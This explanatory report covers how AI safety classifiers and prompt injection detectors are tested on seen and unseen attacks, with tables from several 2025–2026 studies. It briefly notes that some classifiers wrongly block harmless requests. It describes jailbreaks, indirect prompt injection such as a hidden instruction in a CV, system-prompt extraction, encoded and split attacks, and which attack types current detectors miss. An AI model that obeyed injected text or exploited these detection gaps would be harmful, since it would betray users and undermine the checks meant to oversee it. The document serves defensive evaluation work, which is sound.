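# Reporting Seen and Unseen Attack Performance for AI Safety Classifiers

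## What safety classifiers do and what makes an attack unseen

A safety classifier, also called a guardrail or guard model, labels a prompt, document or response as harmful or harmless so that the system can block the harmful ones. Companies that run chatbots and AI agents use these classifiers alongside the main language model. Some classifiers are themselves language models, including downloadable ones from Meta, Google, IBM, NVIDIA, Alibaba and others. Others are probes, which are small classifiers that take as input the numbers a language model computes internally while it processes a text.

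Developers usually test a safety classifier on seen attacks, which come from the same collections as its training data. An unseen attack comes from a source or an attack family (a group of attacks that work by the same mechanism) that was absent from training. Classifiers tend to do worse on unseen attacks, which attackers can also use, so a high score on seen attacks may be a poor guide to protection in use. One proposed remedy is to publish the two scores together. Whether that would help depends on what the scores measure and which of the several meanings of "unseen" is used.

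### From a score to a block

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guardrails against jailbreaks, sorts guardrails by the stage at which they act. A guardrail can check the prompt before it reaches the model, the model's internal signals while it runs, or the response before the user sees it. If the verdict is "block", the system replaces the response with a stock refusal. In an agent, a language model uses tools and works through a task in steps. Agents need a further checkpoint because they also take in emails, web pages and files that other people wrote.

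A deployed system may combine several of these. In Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a probe that needs little compute screens all traffic and sends anything it flags to a stronger stage, which examines the prompt and response together and makes the decision. A flag only triggers this second check, so the probe can raise many false alarms without bothering users. Over one month of real traffic, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. Anthropic's first version had added 0.38% to the refusal rate.

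Most classifiers produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score becomes a block. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, write down the usual rule. Choose a false positive budget α, the share of harmless prompts that the operator is willing to block by mistake. Run the classifier on a set C of harmless prompts, and set the threshold τ at the (1 − α) quantile of their scores:

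τ = Q₁₋α { s(x) : x in C }, and the system flags a prompt x if s(x) > τ.

With 1,000 harmless prompts and a budget of 1%, τ sits at the score that only ten of them exceed.

The choice of threshold can decide the whole result. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) tested a fast prompt classifier on 60 prompts from an attack family unlike its training data. The classifier flagged none of them at its default threshold of 0.25 and all 60 at 0.03. Whether the lower threshold is an improvement depends on how many harmless prompts also score above 0.03.

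### Harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injection

A harmful request is a plain request for something the model should not provide. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a jailbreak as an attack by the system's own user that is meant to get around restrictions on what the model will produce. Often the underlying request is the same and only its presentation changes. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), unsafe responses rose from 11.08% under baseline conditions to 18.65% under jailbreaks across the systems covered. This difference is called the "Resilience Gap" in the benchmark. It compares performance with and without jailbreaks, not performance on seen and unseen attacks.

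Prompt injection exploits a different weakness. Developers put their own instructions and other people's text into a single prompt, and language models have no firm boundary between the two. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate hides an instruction in their CV to approve the application, and the model may follow it. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker is a third party and, as NIST points out, the victim is in many cases the user.

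Nothing in that CV is about a dangerous topic, so a classifier built to spot dangerous topics has little evidence for flagging it. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) found that Meta's LlamaGuard flagged 97.4% of harmful requests but only 28.9% of jailbreaks and 27.4% of indirect injections. A vendor that publishes one detection rate for "attacks" can therefore change that rate substantially by changing the mix of these types in its test set.

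### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose a classifier processes 10,000 prompts, of which 100 are harmful. The counts here are invented.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless prompts | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

Suppose a classifier screens 100 harmful prompts and 9,900 harmless ones, and flags 90 of the harmful prompts and 495 of the harmless ones. Its detection rate, the share of harmful prompts it flags, is 90%. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless prompts it wrongly flags, is 5%. Even at that rate, 495 of the 585 flags are mistakes, because harmless prompts are so much more common.

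A detection rate means little on its own, because a classifier that flags everything scores 100%. A prompt injection detector from the company Deepset came close to this in Fomin's test, flagging 99.8% of attacks and 82.4% of harmless prompts. On the traffic in the table, it would block about 8,160 harmless requests.

Even a stated false positive rate can mislead if it was measured on harmless prompts unlike those real users send. Tehabsim and colleagues tested MTK, a detector that works on a language model's internal signals, with its threshold set to allow 5% false positives on a curated set of instructions. On prompts from real users, the false positive rate was between 11.6% and 27.2% across four language models. On one of them, Llama-2, MTK detected 96.5% of attacks on average but flagged 23.6% of harmless real-user prompts. When the researchers reset the threshold using real-user prompts,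 false positives fell to 5.4%, but average detection of the same attacks fell to 57.0%.

AUC, the area under the ROC curve, doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful input scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Researchers like it because they can compare classifiers without agreeing on an acceptable false positive rate. But AUC averages over all thresholds, while an operator has to choose one, usually with a low false positive rate. MTK on Llama-2 had a mean AUC of 0.935 over twelve attack families but detected only 12.5% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate. Attack scores can also cluster just below the threshold. For one family, detection rose from 11.4% to 100% as the false positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%.

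Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that reach their goal despite the defence. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the guardrail lets it through and the model then produces harmful content, so the rate measures the whole system. In the table, ten harmful prompts pass the classifier. If the model refuses six of them, the attack success rate is 4%, partly because of the model's refusals.

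The gap is the detection rate on seen attacks minus the detection rate on unseen attacks, at the same threshold. A classifier that detects 90% of seen attacks and 60% of unseen ones has a gap of 30 percentage points. Other measures, such as accuracy, can show a gap even when the detection rates are equal. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared the accuracy of guard models (the share of all prompts, harmful and harmless, that they labelled correctly) on 1,300 public prompts and 145 newly written ones. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, but only ten of the new ones were. A guard model that never flagged anything would therefore score about 38% on the public set and 7% on the new set, a difference of 31 points. This effect is too small to explain the large drops that Young found for the best models,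 but it could explain the drops for the most permissive ones.

### Degrees of novelty

A bookshop's chatbot might have a classifier that must block any request for the ending of a detective novel. A test prompt can be new to that classifier in five ways, roughly in order of difficulty.

1. A new sample from a known dataset: the training set contains "Who is the murderer?", and the test set, cut from the same collection, contains "Who turns out to be the killer?"
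2. A new dataset: the test questions come from another shop, whose customers write long, polite emails.
3. A new attack family: every attempt in training was a direct question, and the test prompt asks for a crossword whose answers give the ending away.
4. A prompt written after the classifier was frozen: the developer finishes the classifier in May, and a customer writes a question in June.
5. An attack adapted to the classifier: a customer gets a refusal, rewords the question and keeps trying until something passes.

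Prompts of the first kind are seen attacks, even though the exact words are new. In machine learning, a "held-out set" ordinarily means test data of this kind, kept out of training and tuning, so a vendor can honestly report a held-out score that involves no unseen attack. For one probe, Fomin found an AUC of 0.997 on held-out samples from known datasets and 0.912 when entire datasets were missing from training.

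The order is only rough. A newly written question may repeat an old trick, so a late date rules out contamination (the presence of test items, or close copies, in the training or tuning data) but does not guarantee a new idea. A new attack family also does not always come from a new dataset. Fomin notes that TaskTracker, an earlier probe, was trained without some types of attack, but its training and test data came from the same datasets, so the test prompts were otherwise familiar. A vendor that reports an "unseen" score should say which of these it means.

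Dates also matter because an unseen attack can later become a seen one. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guardrail that its developers update as threats appear. They built test sets for six new threats from live traffic and kept them apart from training. Once such prompts enter a later round of training, the same test set measures performance on seen attacks. NIST similarly notes that an evaluation holds for a particular moment and may change when someone develops a new attack.

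The last item on the list is the adaptive attack, which the attacker revises in response to how the defence behaves. The others are fixed attacks, which anyone can write without regard to the defence under test. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper behind Anthropic's newer system, acknowledges that adversaries typically find ways around defences that used to work. A good score on the first four kinds gives no assurance against adaptive attacks, and Fomin states that a classifier with a small gap between familiar and withheld datasets may still fail against attacks designed to evade it. Fixed attacks can also expose a weak classifier. Tehabsim and colleagues used only published attacks, with no tuning against the detectors, and still found entire families that went almost undetected.

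### Why scores fall on new attacks

A lower score on unseen attacks has at least three possible causes, and they call for different responses.

Contamination makes the seen score too high. If the public test prompts were in the training data, the classifier may have memorised them, and the lower score on new prompts is more accurate. Outsiders can rarely confirm this, because they would need the training data.

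A classifier can rely on surface features even when no test prompt has leaked into its training data. Of the 17 datasets in Fomin's main comparison, six contained only attacks and five only harmless text. A classifier trained on such a mixture can do well by recognising the source, for example by treating text formatted like office email as harmless and text formatted like a certain jailbreak collection as an attack. A simple model identified which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy. Fomin stops short of blaming the gap on these shortcuts, since removing the 14 most suspect features barely changed the AUC. Other features probably carried the same information. Length can have a similar effect. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* describes a Google DeepMind study in which standard probes trained on short texts missed 99% of attacks in long ones. The cause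 was a distribution shift, a difference in kind between the training data and the data met later, rather than contamination.

Accuracy can also fall because the new prompts are harder. Young's public prompts mostly state a harmful purpose outright, while the new ones place it in a plausible professional setting. The top-scoring model, Qwen3Guard-8B, fell from 91.0% accuracy on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Young suspects contamination but says the data cannot prove it. The model might have failed on equally subtle prompts even if they had been public for years. A researcher could check this by running both sets through a classifier trained on neither. If its detection rate is also lower on the new set, at least part of the drop comes from that set's difficulty.

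### The proposal

Current practice relies heavily on public test sets. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, compared guard models in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes one. It ranked them by their average F1 score across three public test sets. F1 combines the share of harmful content caught with the share of flags that are correct. Any vendor can train on those test sets or on similar material.

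The proposed rule would require anyone who publishes a classifier's detection rate on seen attacks to publish its detection rate on unseen attacks alongside it, at the same threshold and with the false positive rate. Several researchers have recommended something close to this. Fomin wants tests on withheld datasets reported alongside conventional tests. Young recommends testing on prompts not derived from public benchmarks and making generalization the primary measure of a guard model. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* calls for shared benchmarks, false positive rates and standardized reporting of how easily safeguards can be bypassed, though its summary does not call for separate seen and unseen scores.

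Reports should be required to give both scores, not just the gap, because a model that already does poorly on public prompts has less accuracy to lose on new ones. The smallest gap in Young's comparison, 6.5 points of accuracy, came from a model that scored 56.2% on public prompts and 49.7% on new ones.

Whether the rule is worth adopting depends on three questions. Is it workable when vendors choose their own training data and outsiders often cannot tell what that data includes? How can anyone protect the unseen set when a prompt stops being unseen as soon as a vendor trains on it? And what does the gap predict about a classifier's performance against the attacks people actually send?

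## Experiments that withhold a dataset or an attack type from training

Researchers can make any attack unseen to a classifier by leaving it out of the training data. They can then measure how much the examples helped by comparing the scores of versions trained with and without the attack. Several researchers published such experiments in 2025 and 2026. Most found that scores dropped sharply without the examples, although one detector's score barely fell.

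### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Leave-one-dataset-out testing applies this idea to each dataset in turn. Fomin borrowed it from research on how well models cope with new kinds of data. The steps are:

1. Choose one of the K datasets, Dᵢ, and remove all of it from the training data.
2. Train a classifier on the other K − 1 datasets.
3. Test that classifier on Dᵢ.
4. Return Dᵢ to the collection and repeat with the next dataset, until every dataset has had its turn.

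The score for each dataset is

LODOᵢ = Metric( f₋ᵢ , Dᵢ ),

where f₋ᵢ is the classifier trained on everything except Dᵢ. If Dᵢ holds only attacks, accuracy on it is simply the detection rate. If it holds only harmless text, accuracy is one minus the false positive rate.

The standard alternative is cross-validation. The researcher shuffles all the prompts together, splits them into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, then repeats until each part has been the test set. Every dataset has prompts in both the training and test sets, so cross-validation measures performance on seen attacks.

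Fomin ran both tests on 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them harmful. Two datasets shared a task and counted as one, so there were 17 rounds. The classifier was a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of a language model's internal numbers at the end of the user's message. With Llama-3.1-8B as the language model, AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 on unseen datasets. The drop was similar or larger with three other language models.

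| Language model | AUC, seen datasets | AUC, unseen datasets | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The four probes' cross-validation scores are within 0.003 of each other, so those scores alone don't show that the two Qwen probes are much weaker on new data.

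AUC requires both harmful and harmless prompts, and many of the datasets contain only one kind, so Fomin calculated the unseen figures by pooling the scores from all 17 rounds. The pooled AUC therefore compares a harmful prompt scored by one classifier with a harmless prompt scored by another. If the classifiers use slightly different scales, the pooled AUC falls even when each one ranks its own test prompts well. Mismatched scales can't fully explain the unseen figures, though, because the AUC within BIPIA, a collection that hides instructions in emails, tables and code, was only 0.655.

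Results for single datasets varied far more than the average suggests. Six datasets came with official test splits, which allowed a direct comparison of accuracy with and without the dataset in training. The drop was 1.2 points for one dataset and 25.4 for another. (The two figures for each dataset come from different samples of it, so the small differences mean little.) Two of the six are especially easy to interpret:

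- Mosscap contains only attempts to extract a secret password. The probe detected 99.5% of them after training on Mosscap and 79.4% without it, a gap of about 20 points.
- Enron contains only office emails, all harmless. The probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of them after training on Enron and 17.4% without it, or about one email in six.

The gap in the proposed rule counts only missed attacks, but the Enron result shows that unfamiliar harmless text can cause just as much trouble. A vendor should therefore also report the false positive rate on harmless text from an unseen source.

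A good result with one language model also does not necessarily carry over to another. InjecAgent is a dataset of instructions planted in the output of an agent's tools. When it was withheld from training, the detection rate on it was 98.9% with Llama-3.1-8B and 0% with Qwen-3.5-2B.

### How a classifier learns where a prompt came from

Mosscap also shows how a seen score can be too high. Every attack in it comes with the same system prompt (a developer's hidden instructions to a model), which tells the model to guard a password. A classifier can get nearly every Mosscap prompt right by recognising that system prompt, without learning anything about attempts to steal passwords.

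Such clues are plentiful. The simple model identified each prompt's dataset with 96.6% accuracy, compared with 5.6% for guessing. This doesn't show whether a safety classifier uses the same clues, so Fomin devised a measure called coefficient retention to investigate.

The measure works on features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal numbers into a large set of features, each of which ideally corresponds to one recognisable concept. The classifier gives each feature j a weight wⱼ. Let wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ be the weight of the same feature when dataset Dᵢ is missing from training. Then

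rⱼ = minᵢ ( wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ ).

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full classifier and 0.4 when the Enron emails are left out of training. If leaving out any other dataset doesn't lower the weight further, the feature's retention is 0.4/2.0, or 0.2. A feature with retention near 1 keeps nearly all its weight whichever dataset is left out. Low retention means the feature's usefulness depends on one dataset, and Fomin calls features with retention below 0.5 shortcuts.

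By this standard, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features (28%) were shortcuts with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 44% with Gemma-3-27B. These percentages depend on the cut-off; for Llama, raising it from 0.3 to 0.7 increases the share from 14% to 56%. A low value also doesn't prove that a feature is spurious, because a feature that correctly identifies a kind of attack found in only one dataset will lose weight when that dataset is withheld.

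The weighted average drop was still 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both attacks and harmless text, so datasets that contain only one or the other don't fully explain the drop.

Fomin then tried seven standard ways to make a classifier depend less on the source of its data. The first six used Llama and the last used Gemma. The numbers below are changes in accuracy on unseen datasets.

| Fix | Change in points |
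|---|---|
| Penalise the classifier when a second network can tell the datasets apart | +0.4 |
| Delete the 16 directions in the internal numbers that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Give small datasets more weight, in proportion to size | −1.0 |
| Give small datasets more weight, using the square root of size | −0.5 |
| Give each attack category equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance harmful and harmless prompts | 0.0 or −0.1 |
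| Set 22 shortcut features to zero | +0.7 |

None of them comes close to closing the gap. The most informative failure was deleting 16 directions that identify the dataset, which raised accuracy by 21.4 points on one unseen dataset and lowered it by 34.4 points on another. Deleting 16 random directions changed accuracy by only 0.02 points on average, so the directions that identify the dataset must also carry information about whether a prompt is an attack.

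Removing the 14 shortcut features barely changed the score, so Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. Much of it may have other causes. Leaving out a dataset removes its formatting, topics and attack methods together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

### Leaving out an attack type

One way to separate these is to withhold an entire kind of attack, whichever dataset it comes from. Fomin did this too, and for two categories the results were close to those from withholding a single dataset. Accuracy on jailbreaks was 70.8% with one dataset withheld and 69.8% with the whole category withheld. For indirect injections, the figures were 62.3% and 61.6%. For plain harmful requests, however, accuracy fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. The language model represents the two datasets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, in similar ways, so withholding one leaves similar examples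 in the training data. A vendor that withheld only one of them could report a flattering "unseen" score without intending to mislead.

*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (Akhi, 2026) removed more of the surface clues. Its 5,441 prompts are synthetic, and most pair an everyday task with a short document. Both attacks and harmless instructions appear inside and outside the document, so a classifier can't tell them apart by position alone. Some harmless prompts also contain words typical of attacks, such as "ignore". The classifier was DeBERTa-v3-base, a small text model from Microsoft that many prompt injection detectors build on.

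On a random split, the classifier scored 100% accuracy. This was an easy test, since 70.1% of the test prompts began with the same 50 characters as some training prompt. Akhi then withheld three attack types from training: instructions disguised by an encoding, split into pieces, or written in other languages. Accuracy fell to 75.5%. Labeling every prompt an attack would have given 66.0% accuracy on the same test set.

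Accuracy understates the drop in detection on unseen attack types. In a repeat of the experiment, the classifier caught all 323 test attacks of the types it had trained on, even though their wording and documents were new. Among the unseen types, it caught 18.2% of the encoded attacks, 88.1% of the split ones and 75% of the eight in other languages, or about 45% overall. The gap in detection rate is therefore roughly 55 points, more than twice the fall in accuracy. New wording cannot be the main cause of the gap, because it did not reduce detection of familiar attack types.

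More data of the same kinds didn't help, since training on a quarter of the prompts gave about the same accuracy as training on all of them. Larger versions of the model also did no better than smaller ones. But adding 24 examples of the encoded and split attacks raised accuracy on a test of those types from 66.7% to 96.5%.

Akhi also tested harmless instructions in new encodings. The classifier correctly passed 92.0% of them before training on the 24 examples, but only 9.3% afterwards. It had learned to treat encoded text as an attack. The training data should also have included harmless encoded text. A vendor that patches its classifier this way could report an excellent detection rate on the attack type while blocking nearly everyone who pastes in encoded text for an ordinary reason.

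### Results with other training and test sets

In the IBM benchmark *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) used one group of datasets for training and ordinary testing and another only for testing. They trained four classifiers themselves. Three were fine-tuned text models, and the fourth was a random forest, a much simpler method that relied only on which words appeared in a prompt. The false positive rates below are calculated from their published precision, recall and sample counts.

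| Classifier | Detection, seen datasets | Detection, unseen datasets | Gap in points | False positives, seen | False positives, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 96.3% | 91.0% | 5.3 | 0.4% | 2.9% |
| BERT | 91.7% | 74.7% | 17.0 | 0.5% | 3.1% |
| GPT2 | 85.9% | 75.5% | 10.4 | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Random forest | 61.8% | 39.6% | 22.2 | 0.1% | 0.02% |

DeBERTa did well here, with a gap of only about five points, but its false positive rate rose about sevenfold, which a report of the gap alone would omit. Its accuracy on the unseen datasets was 96.9%, but a classifier that never flagged anything would have scored 96.5%, because that share of the prompts was harmless.

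The benchmark also had only 376 unseen attacks, and some were similar to attacks in the training data. One of the unseen datasets consists of "Do Anything Now" role-play jailbreaks, and one of the training datasets came from a study of jailbreaks in that style. Zizzo and colleagues removed duplicate prompts, but this doesn't remove prompts that share an idea. They leave open whether simple classifiers really generalise well or whether the public datasets are too narrow to show the difference.

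Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, used three unseen test sets, and the best classifier changed from one to the next. They trained the classifiers on 694 prompts from three public datasets. The first test set combined harmful requests with ordinary instructions, the second combined prompt injections with harmless prompts that deliberately use attack vocabulary, and the third was a large general collection of injections.

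On seen datasets, with the threshold set to allow 1% false positives, DeBERTa detected 74% of attacks and a similar model, RoBERTa, detected 55%. On the first unseen set, DeBERTa detected 34% and RoBERTa 44%, so anyone who chose the model with the higher seen score would have picked the worse one for that set. On the second unseen set, a basic model that uses weighted word counts had the best macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless prompts), at 0.81, compared with 0.60 on the seen datasets.

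A vendor with several unseen test sets could therefore choose the one on which its product does best. However, the seen figures are rough because each seen test set had only 40 harmless prompts. A 1% false positive limit thus allowed no false positives, and one unusual harmless prompt could shift the threshold considerably. The unseen figures also use a threshold chosen separately for each test set, whereas an operator has to choose one in advance.

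### Thresholds and confidence after a shift

In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set the thresholds of three released prompt injection detectors, two from Meta and one from Protect AI, so that each flagged 1% of the harmless prompts in one public dataset. Biswas then used the same thresholds on other kinds of text.

The false positive rate rose from 1% to between 2.7% and 39.7% on harmless emails and tables, depending on the detector. The share of attacks the detectors missed ranged from 1% to 97%. They caught most jailbreaks but missed 69%, 69% and 97% of the instructions that were hidden in a document and changed the model's task without mentioning anything harmful.

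Biswas did not retrain the detectors, so these attacks were new relative to the data used to set the threshold, but not necessarily to the training data. All three detectors missed at least 53% of attacks from the dataset used to set the threshold, and did worse on them than on the jailbreaks. The study therefore measures how well a threshold transfers to other data, not how well training does.

Biswas also measured how confident the detectors were when they missed an attack. Each detector estimates the probability p that a text is an attack, and Biswas averaged 1 − p over the missed attacks. The average was always between 0.99 and 1.00, but the low thresholds guaranteed a high value. A missed attack is one that scores below the threshold, and the thresholds ranged from 0.004 to 0.028, so the average could never have been less than 0.972.

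A stronger result is that a detector can have a low calibration error and still give attacks low scores. A detector is well calibrated if its scores match the actual share of attacks, so that about one in ten of the texts scored at 0.1 are attacks. The usual summary is expected calibration error, the average difference between the predicted and actual shares. On documents that contained scams or misinformation, the larger Meta detector had an error of 0.062, but its average score for the attacks was only about 0.09.

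The two figures are compatible because attacks were rare in the test, which had 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents. Even if the detector had scored every attack zero, those attacks could have added at most 60/838, or about 0.07, to the calibration error. The effect would be smaller in real traffic, where attacks are rarer. A low calibration error on mixed traffic therefore cannot replace a detection rate on unseen attacks.

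A large drop in detection can also come from the threshold alone. Biswas asked a general language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to judge whether texts contained injections. On the hidden task-changing instructions, its AUC was 0.909, so it usually ranked attacks above harmless documents, but at the fixed threshold it missed 80.5% of the attacks. Fomin also found that the best threshold varied across unseen datasets, from 0.01 to 0.73. An operator can't reset the threshold for an attack that nobody has encountered yet, which is a good reason to require that both published scores use the same threshold.

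### A detector that lost almost nothing

The main counterexample is AdvGuard, which Nayan, Ji and colleagues built to stop users from extracting a system prompt (*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, 2026). They tested it on four attack families, withholding one family at a time from training. On average, it detected 99.98% of attacks from the withheld family, with no false positives.

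AdvGuard first checks each query by itself with an ordinary text classifier. It then links each query in a session to the most similar earlier one, if the two are similar enough, and adds up the strength of the links in each cluster of linked queries. A statistical test picks out clusters with unusually high totals. Finally, a small neural network uses the shape of each suspicious cluster to decide whether to block the session.

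Of the four families, one rephrases requests, one searches for effective wording by optimisation, one uses a trained attack agent and one mutates existing prompts. But all four send many similar queries in a row, and the final network receives only the strength and arrangement of the links, not the words. A withheld family may therefore give that network much the same input as the other three.

An experiment in the same paper supports this reading. Using only the text classifier, Nayan and colleagues measured a detection rate of 69% in each of three sets of conversations. Adding the statistical test raised the rate to 100%. That test compares each cluster with the others in the session and needs no examples of attacks, so withholding an attack family from training does not affect it.

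The 99.98% result is good evidence that AdvGuard can recognise persistent, repetitive probing whatever tool produces it, but weak evidence about other kinds of attack, such as one that succeeds with a single query. Nayan and colleagues acknowledge that very short sessions may escape detection, and exclude attackers who spread their queries over several accounts. In their main test, which mixed attacks with ordinary traffic, detection ranged from 91.14% to 100%.

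The same doubt applies to any score on a "withheld family", because researchers often name families after the tool or paper that produced them. Tehabsim and colleagues tested detectors on twelve jailbreak families, three of which were versions of one persuasion technique written by different language models. Training on two of these and testing on the third would be a poor test of how well a detector handles new attacks. In another family, every prompt contained the same harmful request with a different string of characters attached. A detector could catch them all by recognising that request, so the researchers rebuilt the family with 850 different requests.

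A better approach is to define the families before the test. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* groups jailbreaks by the mechanism they use to get past a model's safeguards, with written boundaries and fixed rules for assigning each attack. A vendor that withheld one of the benchmark's eight categories would at least be using someone else's definition of "different". Two mechanisms can still produce the same signal in whatever a detector measures, as AdvGuard's four families do, so the vendor should also state what the withheld attacks have in common with the ones in training.

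### Limits of controlled training

These experiments can show what causes a classifier to miss attacks. When Akhi added 24 examples and changed nothing else, detection rose, so the missing examples had caused most of the earlier failures. Comparing a finished product's scores on old and new prompts, as Young did, cannot show whether lower scores on the new prompts come from missing training examples or from harder prompts.

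Only someone who controls the training can use this method. Outsiders can only test the finished detector, as five of these studies did with the same version of Protect AI's detector. On Akhi's data, it caught all 300 encoded attacks but only 36.7% of 60 injections written by people. Fomin found that it caught every attempt to extract a password but only 8% of indirect injections. Akinrele and Gowda measured 0.3% detection at a 5% false positive rate on the test set with deliberately confusing harmless prompts. Biswas found that it missed 69% of task-changing instructions in documents. It caught 21.7% of attacks on the datasets that Zizzo and colleagues used to train their own classifiers, and 55.1% on the datasets they withheld from training.

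The labels "seen" and "unseen" describe the IBM classifiers, not Protect AI's, so the last pair does not show a negative gap. None of the five research teams controlled the detector's training, so their scores show where it is weak but not whether missing training examples are the reason.

A vendor can run this experiment on its own product, but leaving out each of 17 datasets in turn means training 17 classifiers. Each takes minutes to train if it is a linear probe, but training that many large guard models could be prohibitively expensive. The results also apply to those 17 classifiers, not the one on sale, which has probably trained on all the data. A cheaper option is to permanently exclude one or two attack families from the final product's training data, though the vendor would then be knowingly selling a classifier without the best training available.

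Attackers who adapt are outside the method's reach altogether, because every withheld attack in these datasets is a fixed attack.

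## Tests with newly written prompts

Outsiders cannot retrain a vendor's classifier, but they can write new prompts after it was trained and compare its score on those with its score on public prompts. The public prompts stand in for seen attacks because any vendor could have trained on them.

### Young's ten guard models

In November 2025, Young tested ten downloadable guard models on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Of the 800 harmful public prompts, 700 come from two collections of jailbreaks and 100 are plain harmful requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark. Most of the 500 harmless ones are ordinary conversations. Young wrote 135 new prompts that a guard model should block and ten that it should allow. The two largest groups of new prompts present a request as academic research (47 prompts) or as company business, such as a security test (28). Each model received each prompt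 once, and a program sorted its answers into refusals and approvals.

| Model | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B (IBM) | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B (Meta) | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B (Meta) | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 |
| ShieldGemma-9B (Google) | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B (IBM) | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 |
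| ShieldGemma-2B (Google) | 66.2% | 27.6% | 38.6 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B (NVIDIA) | 64.8% | 24.1% | 40.6 |
| WildGuard-7B (Allen AI) | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B (Alibaba) | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 |

Every listed model did worse on the new prompts. Young interprets this as overfitting to public benchmarks and suggests that organisations expecting new attacks may be better off with Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B or LlamaGuard-3-1B, which had the smallest drops. The table omits the tenth model, a community version of LlamaGuard that detected only 4.5% of all harmful prompts. Some of the paper's figures show a larger drop, from 91% to 24%, but that compares Qwen3Guard's score on the public prompts with Nemotron's score on the new ones.

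### How the mix of prompts changes the gap

These scores are accuracies, so they depend on how many of the prompts are harmless. If a share π of the prompts is harmful, a classifier with detection rate d and false positive rate f has

accuracy = πd + (1 − π)(1 − f).

In Young's public set, π is 800/1,300, or 61.5%. In the new set it is 135/145, or 93.1%. A classifier with exactly the same d and f on both sets would therefore still lose

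(0.931 − 0.615) × (1 − f − d) = 0.316 × (1 − f − d)

in accuracy. Across all of Young's prompts, LlamaGuard-3-8B detected 21.8% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the harmless ones, so the mix alone would cost it about 24 points. Its reported drop is 26.2. Qwen3Guard detected 82.0% and wrongly flagged 8.8%, so the mix would cost it only about 3 of its 57 points.

Detection rates on harmful prompts alone avoid this problem. Young does not give them separately for the two sets, but the published totals nearly determine them. The calculation below is a reanalysis and does not appear in Young's paper. For Qwen3Guard it goes as follows:

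1. The model got 82.0% of all 935 harmful prompts right, which is 767 detections.
2. It got 33.8% of the 145 new prompts right, which is 49.
3. Ten of the new prompts are harmless. Let b be the number of those that it correctly passed, somewhere from 0 to 10.
4. It therefore detected 49 − b of the 135 new harmful prompts and 767 − (49 − b), or 718 + b, of the 800 public ones.

The gap in detection rate is

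(718 + b)/800 − (49 − b)/135.

With b = 0, the gap is 89.8% minus 36.3%, or about 53 points. With b = 10, it is 91.0% minus 28.9%, or about 62 points. LlamaGuard-3-8B made 204 detections in all and got 36 new prompts right, and the same steps give it a gap between −6 and 3 points.

| Model | Detection, public | Detection, new | Gap in points | False positive rate, both sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
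| Qwen3Guard-8B | 90–91% | 29–36% | 53 to 62 | 8.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 84–85% | 37–44% | 39 to 48 | 8.2% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 82–83% | 43–50% | 31 to 40 | 12.0% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 48–49% | 19–26% | 22 to 31 | 10.2% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 48–49% | 22–30% | 18 to 27 | 5.7% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 58–59% | 47–55% | 3 to 12 | 35.9% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 32–34% | 24–32% | 0 to 9 | 4.1% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 49–51% | 46–53% | −4 to 5 | 34.3% |
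| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 21–22% | 19–27% | −6 to 3 | 2.7% |

Models that rarely flag harmless text probably passed most of the ten harmless prompts, so their true gaps are likely near the upper end of the range. Even so, Young's conclusion that every model degrades substantially on new prompts holds for only five of these nine models. ShieldGemma-9B's drop, reported as 27.8 points, is at most 9.

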